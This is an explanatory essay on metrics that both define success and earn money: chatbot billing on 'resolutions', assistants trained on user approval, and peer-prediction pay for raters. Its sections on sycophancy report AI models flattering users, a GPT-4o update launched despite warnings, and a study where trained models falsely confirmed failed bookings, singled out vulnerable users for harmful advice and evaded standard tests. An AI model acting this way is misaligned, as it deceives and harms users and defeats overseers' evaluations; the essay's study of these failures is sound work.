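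Intercom also protects itself from its buyers by charging when a member of the buyer's staff joins a conversation after Fin has answered but before the customer has asked for more help. *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a buyer's post on Intercom's forum (bosbeest, 2025), describes the effect on a company that supplies photography equipment to museums and theme parks, where every minute of a breakdown costs money. When Fin gave wrong instructions, staff stepped in at once and the company paid for a resolution. It would have paid nothing if staff had waited for the customer to try the wrong steps and ask for a person.

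According to bosbeest, Intercom designed the rule to stop buyers from avoiding the fee by interrupting good answers. Another forum user suggested letting staff override Fin for free and investigating accounts that did so unusually often. Intercom announced at an event in May 2025 that it would stop charging when staff replied after Fin, but then told bosbeest, in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (2025), that the announcement had been a mistake. Under the terms Sher sets out, Intercom drops the charge if Fin said it had no answer, but not if Fin gave a wrong one.

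### What buyers can check

A buyer can read every conversation that Intercom charged for. In the invented example, a fifth of the billed conversations are failures, so a random sample of 50 would contain about ten. The buyer can then complain, pause Fin or change supplier. In this respect, Fin's coupling is weaker than the one at Sears.

The buyer bosbeest did such a count. Over four weeks, Fin took part in 40 conversations and marked 16 as resolved, or 40 per cent. Bosbeest read those 16 and judged that Fin had not solved 9 of them. That leaves 7 out of 40, or 17.5 per cent, although the post gives 12.5. This is a small sample from an unhappy buyer with unusual equipment, so it doesn't represent Fin's customers in general, but it does show that the check takes little work.

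Buyers, however, have mixed incentives to check whether conversations billed as resolved really were. A customer who gives up without complaining takes up no staff time, so a support manager with an automation target benefits from the same miscount as the seller. The lost sales come later, outside the support department, when the customer stops buying.

### Zendesk's check by a second model

Zendesk, a competitor of Intercom, adds a check before it charges. In an article on outcome pricing, it criticises platforms that log a resolution after a short wait, whether or not the customer got what they needed. Under rules it introduced in May 2026, Zendesk waits until the customer has been silent for 72 hours, then uses a language model to judge whether the chatbot satisfied the request. A conversation that passes is a *verified resolution*, and one that fails is a *contained resolution*, meaning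 only that the chatbot handled it and the customer did not ask for more. A listing on Amazon's AWS marketplace gives a price of $1.50 per automated resolution.

Zendesk charges buyers only for verified resolutions, according to its *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026). In *The Hidden Cost of Zendesk's 72-Hour "Automated Resolution"* (2026), Shekhar, chief technical officer of Robylon, which sells a rival product, says the May change made unverified resolutions free. But Zendesk's announcement said buyers would "continue" to pay only for verified resolutions, and the older rules in its *About automated resolutions for AI agents* already exempted conversations that failed the check. Under those rules, the check ran by default on some chat conversations only two hours after the first message.

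Zendesk did change the automated resolution rate it reports. Before 18 May 2026, the rate counted only verified resolutions. It now also counts contained ones, and Zendesk warned buyers that their rates might go up. Zendesk also applied the new categories to as much as two years of past conversations. The reported rate and the invoice now use different counts, which loosens the coupling between measurement and payment, but the reported rate uses the less demanding standard. Buyers can still see verified and contained resolutions separately on their dashboards.

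Zendesk runs the model that checks conversations and earns money when one passes, so the check is not independent. Zendesk gains $1.50 when the model wrongly passes a failure and loses $1.50 when it wrongly rejects a success, which gives the company more reason to find and fix the second kind of error. A checker working for the buyer would have the opposite interest. Zendesk does make its decisions open to challenge by showing administrators which tier each conversation received and why. In May 2026, it added a table of the tickets that count as automated resolutions.

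Even an impartial model would have only the transcript to judge from, and unhappy customers are often polite. In *What sentiment analysis can't see*, Potteiger (2026) had the language model GPT-5.4 estimate customer satisfaction in 70,450 support conversations that a fundraising platform held through Intercom and Fin. Customers had rated 3,911 of them from 1 to 5. The model caught 31 per cent of the conversations that customers rated 3 or lower, and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of those rated higher. One customer who complained of a double charge, no refund and "a definite run around" gave a rating of 1, but the model estimated a 4.

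If Zendesk's check made errors at these rates in the invented example, it would pass 582 of the 600 customers whom the chatbot helped and about 104 of the 150 silent failures. Zendesk would charge for 686 resolutions, 15 per cent of them false, compared with 20 per cent if silence alone counted as a resolution. The reported rate would be about 69 per cent under the old formula and 75 per cent under the new one.

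The study is only a rough guide. It measured satisfaction, not resolution, and a customer can dislike a correct answer. Potteiger's firm also sells this kind of analysis. Zendesk asks its model a different question and may get better results.

### Training on resolutions

Intercom trains its models on resolution outcomes as well as charging for them. When it began building its own models, it announced that they would learn from "every successful resolution", beginning with the models that choose which help articles to use. VentureBeat reports that Intercom used real resolution outcomes to train Apex 1.0, the model that writes Fin's answers, through reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that scores well. Intercom describes a flywheel in which data from Fin's conversations helps to train the next model. When one large gaming company switched to Apex, its resolution rate rose overnight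 from 68 to 75 per cent.

None of these accounts specifies whether a silent exit counts as a success in training. If it does, training would push the model equally towards the last two rows of the table. VentureBeat reports that Intercom also wanted the model to recognise when a customer was still frustrated, which gives some reason for optimism because the model could not learn this from the billing rule alone.

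The same doubt affects comparisons between models. In Intercom's tests, Apex 1.0 had a resolution rate of 73.1 per cent, against 71.1 per cent for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The two-point lead could mean that Apex helped two more customers in every hundred, or that two more left without replying. For Apex 2.0, Intercom instead advertises two improvements over its predecessor that customers can't produce by leaving: 8.6 per cent more confirmed resolutions and 16.5 per cent fewer hallucinations, or made-up statements.

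At a minimum, Zendesk uses resolution rates to choose its models. OpenAI, one of its suppliers, says Zendesk tracks the live resolution rate alongside measures such as speed. As with feeds, choosing models this way can favour a model that produces more silent exits. Zendesk also promotes a "resolution learning loop", but Forrester analysts wrote in 2026 that the company had yet to prove the loop could work autonomously.

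### How many resolutions are false

Nobody appears to have published an independent measurement of how many billed resolutions are false, for Fin, Zendesk or any other seller. Shekhar puts Zendesk's overcount at 15 to 30 per cent and attributes the range to buyers, but gives no data.

A chatbot's resolution rate can depend heavily on how the vendor counts visitors who stop replying. Outlearn, a small vendor, counted 29,003 conversations between October 2025 and August 2026. Its agent closed 46 per cent as resolved and handed 6 per cent to a person. In the remaining 48 per cent, the visitor left or stopped after a quick answer. Counting all of these as resolved would raise the rate to 94 per cent. Many of those visitors probably got what they needed, so even if Outlearn judged all of its own resolutions correctly, the true rate could lie almost anywhere between 46 and 94 per cent.

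Measuring the errors directly is feasible. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), experts assessed whether a deployed support agent had addressed customers' needs, separately from how many conversations it automated. Across 747 interactions, 25.9 per cent of those in the comparison group had at least one error, compared with 9.3 per cent of those with a newly trained agent. After launch, the new agent's average daily automation rate was between 84 and 88 per cent, but that rate alone would not have shown how often its interactions contained errors.

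A company that runs its own chatbot can accept a lower automation rate without losing a fee. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million customers, handles this trade-off. Handing hard cases and frustrated customers to staff usually raises satisfaction but lowers the share of cases the chatbot settles. Nubank therefore measures the two separately, asking customers after a conversation how likely they are to recommend the service. It also requires a minimum level of agreement between human raters before it trusts a language model to grade conversations. In its card-delivery service, a new agent raised the satisfaction score by 37 points and the share of cases settled without staff by 29 points. Nubank saves on wages when the chatbot handles more cases, but it bears the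 loss when a badly served customer closes an account.

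## Assistants trained on their users' approval

OpenAI sells subscriptions to ChatGPT and, since February 2026, advertising beside the free version's answers, so its income depends on how many people keep using ChatGPT. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT partly on whether users liked its answers. An answer that pleases a user can therefore count as good in training and help keep that user as a customer. One likely result is *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much.

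### From ratings to training

A reward model, which supplies the score used in training, usually learns from pairs. People see two answers to the same question and choose one. The reward model gives each answer a number r, and its developers adjust it until the numbers predict people's choices by the rule

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that leads by 1 wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that leads by 2 wins 88 per cent.

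A thumbs-up comes without a second answer to compare, so developers train the reward model to predict the chance that a reply will get a thumbs-up. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a study from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much this reduces accuracy. They kept one answer from each pair in a public set of paired choices and trained a reward model on those alone. It predicted people's choices only 3 per cent less accurately.

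The assistant then writes replies to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The result depends on their relative weights. Suppose the main reward gives a candid reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while a reward based on thumbs-up data gives them 0.3 and 0.8. If the second reward has weight w, the candid reply scores 0.6 + 0.3w in total and the flattering one 0.4 + 0.8w. The flattering reply scores higher when w exceeds 0.4, even though the main reward hasn't changed.

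The same clicks also help to predict income. Han and colleagues compared the first-day feedback of people who tried Meta's assistant with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days after they started. A share of heart reactions ten percentage points higher went with 8 per cent higher odds of staying. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5 per cent higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7 per cent lower odds. The researchers adjusted for how much people used the assistant on the first day, but people who already meant to stay may have clicked more hearts.

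Return visits serve both purposes even more directly. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that the company watches whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*).

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure for the team behind ChatGPT. The team was then updating GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Engineers built many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety.

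The update changed how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, which assigns different versions of the model to different groups of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one candidate, which employees called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But this test could hardly have caught the fault, because it checked whether users approved of a model that OpenAI had trained to win their approval.

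OpenAI also had a check that did not depend on users. Its Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and found it too eager to validate the user and keep the conversation going. Team members opened an internal chat channel to discuss the problem. According to OpenAI, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had not asked them to look for sycophancy and had no launch test for it. Its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy.

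The company had favourable numbers, but a few specialists were uneasy. It launched the model because users in the test had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. As at Wells Fargo, the company had a second measurement but did not act on it.

The launch began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

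OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May also discussed the thumbs-up reward and the testers' doubts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that people inside the company reached a matching diagnosis, that training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked.

The sources differ on how well the rollback worked. OpenAI described the restored version, a late-March update that employees called GG, as more balanced. But Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had just written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG because an older version would have lost recent gains in mathematics, science and coding.

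### Comparisons by the million and the drive for daily users

Thumbs-up clicks were only part of the approval data. A larger part came from ChatGPT showing users two responses side by side millions of times a day and recording which they preferred, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). People involved in the training said the company called this method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization".

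Early versions of GPT-4o that relied heavily on this data showed little improvement on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote. People who worked on the model told Schechner and colleagues that some staff had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe. One person described the rise in daily users as a "wow" bump.

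The harm is harder to measure than the growth. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. Neither number measures how many crises the chatbot caused, since some of these people might have fallen ill anyway.

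A study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology addresses more directly whether return visits measure usefulness. The researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't prove that heavy use harms people, since those who are lonely or distressed may turn to a chatbot more often. But frequent return visits can't show that users are doing well.

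In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which it described as less effusively agreeable. The child-advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But many users found it cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange". Four employees with access to the company's messages told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he warned staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. In December, after Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI on LM Arena, Altman declared a "code red". Schechner and colleagues quote his memo, in which he asked for "better use of user signals" and named first place on LM Arena as an example of the goal. OpenAI replied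 that it balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, and that it had adjusted training to keep user feedback from counting too much.

### Hearts, goodbyes and longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app of chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company tried to get more users to come back. The company trained reward models on users' reactions during conversations, such as whether they carried on. Its chatbot was built on GPT-J, a language model that was small even at the time. The chatbot wrote four candidates for each reply, and a reward model picked one. Over thirty days, the researchers compared three reward models with a chatbot that had none, and measured how many users came back.

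| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users retained at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will carry on | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user won't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three reward models, the one that predicted whether the user would continue the conversation produced the longest conversations but retained the fewest users. Avoiding replies that users rejected did more to bring them back. Other versions, trained on more data, lengthened conversations by up to 70 per cent. Chai treated engagement and entertainment as the purpose of the product and did not measure how the conversations affected users.

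In a 2025 experiment, Meta trained a general assistant on a milder kind of approval. Users of Meta AI can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and do so for about one reply in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million labelled replies to predict these hearts. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, based on expert ratings, to train three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight hearts received. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

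| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The highest weight raised hearts by 28 per cent, but it also led the model to end conversations for no reason. People often give a heart as they sign off, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. When sent repeated gibberish, the model said goodbye in every reply. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

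Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 16 per cent, but a percentage means little on a scale with no natural zero. If the scores follow the rule for paired choices given earlier, a drop of 0.25 means a typical answer from the third model would beat one from the first about 44 per cent of the time, which is a modest loss. The heart model's poor ability to tell factual replies from false ones is a more serious limit. Its largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks.

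Needless goodbyes tend to shorten visits, so a company that also tracked retention would have a reason to fix them. Tracking retention would not give it the same reason to fix flattery, since HH increased both users' approval and their likelihood of returning daily.

### Learning which users to flatter

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when approval is the only reward. The researchers used language models to play the users because training a harmful chatbot on real people would have been costly and unethical. They started with a small Llama model that already had safety training, collected simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, retrained the model on them and repeated the cycle.

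The model learned harmful behaviour in all four settings within a few rounds. In one, users asked it to book travel, but the booking tool failed without their seeing it. Users tended to rate the model lower when it mentioned the failure, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another, users asked about politics, and the model learned to agree with even the most extreme views. In a third, users wondered whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.

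In the fourth setting, which resembled therapy, the researchers dropped the assumption that every user would reward bad advice. They made as few as 2 per cent of the users gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and only these users approved when it encouraged a destructive habit. The trained model identified them from details in their background and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else proper advice. The result held even when the researchers didn't describe those users as gullible.

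The researchers wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation, and they concede that real people would often behave differently, especially in the smoking example, where the simulated users went on to enjoy the harmful choice. But their argument requires only that a small minority of users reward bad advice, and the 2 per cent result makes this assumption much easier to accept. No one has measured how often commercial assistants learn to single out such people.

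Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because a model usually has no information about the individual who will grade it. Past chats give an assistant with memory a good deal of information about its user. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

Two remedies only partly worked. Williams and colleagues mixed in ordinary safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, but harmful advice in the therapy setting hardly decreased. They also had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before training. This stopped the false booking confirmations, but the assistant learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this subtler tactic, and users still rewarded it. Neither remedy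 changed who did the grading, as decoupled approval tries to do by collecting feedback on an action other than the one taken.

### Why flattery earns high ratings

Real people rate flattery highly, at least in personal matters. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta endorsed what a user had done. The models were given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases on average. Given statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they endorsed the act 47 per cent of the time.

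The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read either a reply that took their side or one that didn't. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, those whose chatbot had taken their side were 25 per cent more convinced that they were right and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels.

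Participants nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. They also trusted the model more, and in the live chat they were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. A company collects the same kind of information when it asks users which response they prefer and counts who returns.

The experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones. They had no neutral reply because readers tended to take neutral replies as support. They also measured participants' intentions after a single conversation, with no follow-up to see whether participants apologised or tired of the flattery after a month.

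Warning people may not help much. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford (2026) that users know that models flatter. Yet participants often described the chatbot that had agreed with them as fair or objective. The flattering replies swayed them as much when they thought an AI had written the text as when they thought a person had. Tone made no significant difference to their judgement either, so a colder tone would not fix an assistant that still agrees with the user.

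### What users know that experts don't

Companies have reasons to listen to users besides the money. Han and colleagues argue that paid raters follow guidelines written by researchers, and that their priorities may differ from users' priorities. A user knows whether a recipe suited what was in the fridge, or whether a draft email sounded right. OpenAI makes the narrower point that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Chai's results support this, since learning to avoid rejected replies improved retention more than learning to prolong the chat.

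Replacing users with paid expert raters removes the link to revenue but not people's preference for agreement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a 2023 Anthropic study of 266 common misconceptions, in which models trained to predict human preferences often scored a well-written answer that confirmed the user's mistake higher than an accurate one.

Subscriptions offer a further defence, because someone who pays every month can cancel if the assistant's advice turns out badly. That gives the company reason to care about more than a momentary click. This works when the customer eventually learns the truth. Customers will think less of the company if the assistant's code fails to run or the hotel room it promised was never booked. But if a chatbot persuades someone that a quarrel was entirely the other side's fault, that person may never discover the error, and part of the harm falls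 on a friend who isn't the customer and gets no apology.

The return of GPT-4o for subscribers shows that paying customers can reward a model for the attachment they feel to it. One user told Altman that people's strong bonds with the model were a measure of its success. Such users were unusually devoted and may have been right about their own lives, but their protests pushed OpenAI to bring back a model it had just replaced with a safer one. In February 2026, a small group was still begging Altman not to shut it down (Fortune, 2026).

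### Tests that can stop a launch

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. These promises directly address the failure of April 2025. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not published the technical details of its fixes or the thresholds models must meet, and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them. Without published thresholds, outsiders can't tell whether the tests would block the launch of a popular model.

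Anthropic built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, three years before OpenAI's rollback, and published a set of test questions. Cheng and colleagues still found that its models, among others, sided with users too often. Many older tests check whether a model agrees with a false statement, but Cheng and colleagues measured whether it endorses the user's conduct, so a model that passes those older tests can still fail theirs.

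Misbehaviour aimed at particular users is even harder to catch. Williams and colleagues ran their manipulative models through standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and many of the models scored no worse than before training. Safety training sometimes improved the scores while the harmful advice continued. The tests used general questions, but the models misbehaved only with particular users. The researchers recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, which only the developer has.

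A launch test can also favour flattery. Han and colleagues found that their heart model's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts across ten versions of Meta's assistant. They suggest using the model to block any version that would earn fewer hearts, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. A less flattering model could fail such a test because users liked it less, which is how many users felt about GPT-5 compared with GPT-4o.

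### Satisfaction over a longer period

In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Choosing how to measure that is difficult. If the company counts who is still using ChatGPT after a month, the same signal still both defines a good answer and brings in revenue, only over a longer period. HH had already done well on daily return. Meta's researchers name retention as a possible future training target but warn that it is hard to model, because it depends on much besides any one reply.

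A better measure would ask people later how things turned out, for instance whether they had made up with the friend or a bank had accepted the business plan. Cheng and colleagues likewise recommend that developers look beyond short-term satisfaction to long-term social outcomes. Such a survey would cost more than counting logins. It would also miss people whose views had shifted to fit the advice, as surveys of social media feeds do.

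OpenAI's later changes have mostly concerned personality. It built GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with users who missed GPT-4o's warmth in mind, and let people adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. These controls could separate friendliness from automatic agreement, but they don't measure either. In 2026 the company also began reducing "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, according to TechRadar's *'Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity' one ChatGPT user says*. Teasers give users a reason to continue the conversation, so this change may have reduced engagement.

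### Advertisements beside the answers

Altman's code red of December 2025 delayed OpenAI's work on advertising, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported, but ads appeared two months later for users of the free version and of Go, a paid plan. By the end of August 2026, ads were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers that autumn, up from 20,000 in late August. OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) says that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and introduces ads with pictures.

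OpenAI chooses ads separately from writing answers. *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes one system that writes the reply and another that turns the conversation into search queries, finds possible ads and has a language model nominate candidates. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that an auction then helps decide which ad appears. Advertisers see totals such as views and clicks but not the chats.

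This separation protects against one obvious abuse, in which a hotel chain pays to have the assistant recommend its rooms. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) doubts that the arrangement will last. He notes that OpenAI reserved the right to add new formats, objectives and ways of buying ads, and he expects the simple links of the first version to become far more elaborate, as they did at Google and Facebook.

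Even if ads were kept permanently separate from answers, ad income would still depend on how much people use ChatGPT. A subscriber who pays a flat fee brings in no more money by chatting for an extra hour, and the extra answers use the company's computing power. On the free version, another hour gives OpenAI more chances to show an ad. Advertising therefore gives OpenAI more reason to favour a model that brings people back, and it had already chosen such a model in April 2025, before it sold any ads in ChatGPT.

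## Raters paid for agreeing with one another

A company that doesn't want to rely on its users' approval can instead pay raters to label images, mark posts as abusive or choose the better of two chatbot answers. It then has to find out whether the raters did the work, but checking every label would take as much effort as labelling the items again. Kamar and Horvitz (2012) add in *Incentives for Truthful Reporting in Crowdsourcing* that neither the customer nor the platform supplying the workers may know the task well enough to evaluate the answers.

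When there is no other way to check a label, the usual solution is to give each item to several raters and compare their answers. The majority answer becomes the label, and raters who match it, or who match another rater chosen at random, earn more or keep getting work. Agreement is then a coupled signal, because it determines both which label counts as correct and what the rater earns.

The simplest version, *output agreement*, pays two raters when they give the same answer. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 payment rules and traces this one to a computer game from 2004. The game showed the same picture to two randomly matched players and gave them points when both typed the same word. It produced image labels cheaply, but it gave players no reason to use knowledge that their partners lacked. A player who recognises an Iberian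 lynx is more likely to score by typing "lynx", because the partner probably doesn't know the species.

### What blind agreement earns

Suppose raters check posts for abuse, and 90 per cent of the posts are fine. A rater who looks at a post judges it correctly 80 per cent of the time, and raters make their mistakes independently. Two honest raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

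0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

An honest rater calls 74 per cent of posts "fine", since 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A rater who always answers "fine" without looking therefore agrees with an honest colleague 74 per cent of the time and earns more than an honest rater. If all raters do this, they agree 100 per cent of the time.

Even a rater who has looked carefully has a reason to lie. Fine posts are so common that 69 per cent of the posts that look bad to one rater are actually fine. A second, honest rater will call such a post "fine" 62 per cent of the time. If the first rater is paid for matching the second, they earn more on average by answering "fine", whatever they saw.

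Once all the raters answer "fine" without looking at the items, none of them gains by checking them again, because a lone honest rater would match the others only 74 per cent of the time. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*, a stable situation in which all participants are paid for giving the same answer regardless of the item.

A company that measured only agreement between raters would think quality had risen from 68 to 100 per cent. Overall accuracy would not expose the problem either, because a majority vote among three honest raters judges 89.6 per cent of posts correctly and the blind raters judge 90 per cent correctly. But the blind raters catch none of the bad posts, while the honest majority catches about nine in ten.

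### Paying for a prediction of the next answer

*Peer prediction* is a family of payment rules that score a report against other people's reports when no correct answer is available. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005. Their method relies on a *proper scoring rule*, which gives forecasters the highest expected pay when they state their real beliefs. One such rule pays 1 − (1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − p² if it doesn't, where p is the stated probability. Someone who believes there is a 70 per cent chance of rain expects 0.79 from saying so and 0.70 from claiming to be certain of rain.

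In peer prediction, the rater reports what they saw, and the system converts the report into a forecast of another rater's answer. In the example, "fine" becomes a forecast that the other rater will say "fine" with probability 78 per cent, and "bad" becomes a forecast of 62 per cent. The scoring rule above then gives these payments.

| Rater's report | Other rater says "fine" | Other rater says "bad" |
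|---|---|---|
| "Fine" | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| "Bad" | 0.85 | 0.62 |

If the other rater is honest, someone who saw a bad post expects to earn 0.76 for saying so and 0.73 for saying "fine", so honesty is now stable, which it was not under output agreement. But raters average 0.81 when everyone is honest and get 0.95 when everyone answers "fine" regardless of the post. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) describes this as typical of the method. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof that, when two raters give a yes-or-no answer on a single item, any rule that collects only their answers and makes honesty stable also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

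The calculation also requires the company to know how common bad posts are and how accurate its raters are. The raters must share those beliefs and revise them in the same way, which Lehmann considers unlikely in most real uses. Kamar and Horvitz object that a correct rater can unfairly lose pay by being paired with a careless one. Their alternative scores each report by how well it predicts the group's final answer, calculated without that rater's report. This makes pay less dependent on one partner, but the final answer still comes from the raters.

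Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, removes the need for the company to know the raters' starting beliefs. It asks each rater for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer then scores

log (actual share of raters who gave it / predicted share)

and the prediction earns a separate score for accuracy. The rule therefore rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people expected. Suppose a large group judges a post that really is bad. About 80 per cent will say "bad", but their predictions for that answer will average only 34.3 per cent because everyone knows that most posts are fine. Using natural logarithms and the geometric average that Prelec's rule requires, "bad" scores 0.85 and "fine" scores −1.17.

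The truth serum needs many raters per item, which makes it expensive for routine labelling. It also assumes that they start from the same beliefs, and Lehmann notes that published data often show the opposite. Other researchers have found that it has dishonest equilibria that pay raters at least as much as honesty does.

### Subtracting the agreement expected anyway

Blind raters, who answer without examining the items, match each other's answers on unrelated items as well as on shared ones. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) uses this to identify them. In the simplest version of its rule, a rater gains 1 point for matching a colleague on an item they both judged, and loses 1 point if their answer on a second item matches the colleague's answer on a third.

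Two raters who always say "fine" gain 1 and lose 1, so they earn nothing. A blind rater paired with an honest one also earns nothing on average, because 0.74 − 0.74 = 0. Two honest raters agree on the shared item 68 per cent of the time. Across different items, they match with probability 0.74² + 0.26² = 0.6152. Each therefore earns

0.68 − 0.6152 = 0.0648

or about 0.065 per item.

The subtraction also removes the reason to hide an unpopular answer. When a rater sees a bad post, an honest colleague has a 38 per cent chance of saying "bad", compared with 26 per cent for posts in general. Reporting "bad" therefore earns a net 12 percentage points on average. Reporting "fine" loses 12, because the colleague's chance of saying "fine" has fallen from 74 to 62 per cent. The rater does better by reporting "bad", even though the colleague will probably disagree.

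Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honesty form the best-paid equilibrium, although raters would earn the same if they all looked carefully and then reversed every answer. The proof requires two possible answers, several similar and independent items per rater, and raters who don't know whom the system will compare them with. It also assumes that raters who make no effort do no better than guessing. If each item has even a tiny chance of having a trustworthy rater among its judges, honest effort becomes essentially the only equilibrium.

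The incentive in the example is small, so the company has to multiply it. If looking at a post takes two cents' worth of effort, the full point for agreement must be worth at least 31 cents. The scores are also noisy. If the rule uses only one comparison across items for each payment, an honest rater would need to rate several hundred posts for their average score to be reliably above zero. Shnayder and Parkes simulated payment rules on three million student assessments from the online-course platform edX. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, they connect such variability with fairness and with how participants learn.

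Shnayder and colleagues extend the rule to more than two answers. Suppose raters choose whether a face looks joyful, happy or sad. One rater's "joyful" makes another's "happy" more likely, so treating the two as a plain disagreement could punish honest work. Their *Correlated Agreement* rule first calculates, for every pair of answers i and j,

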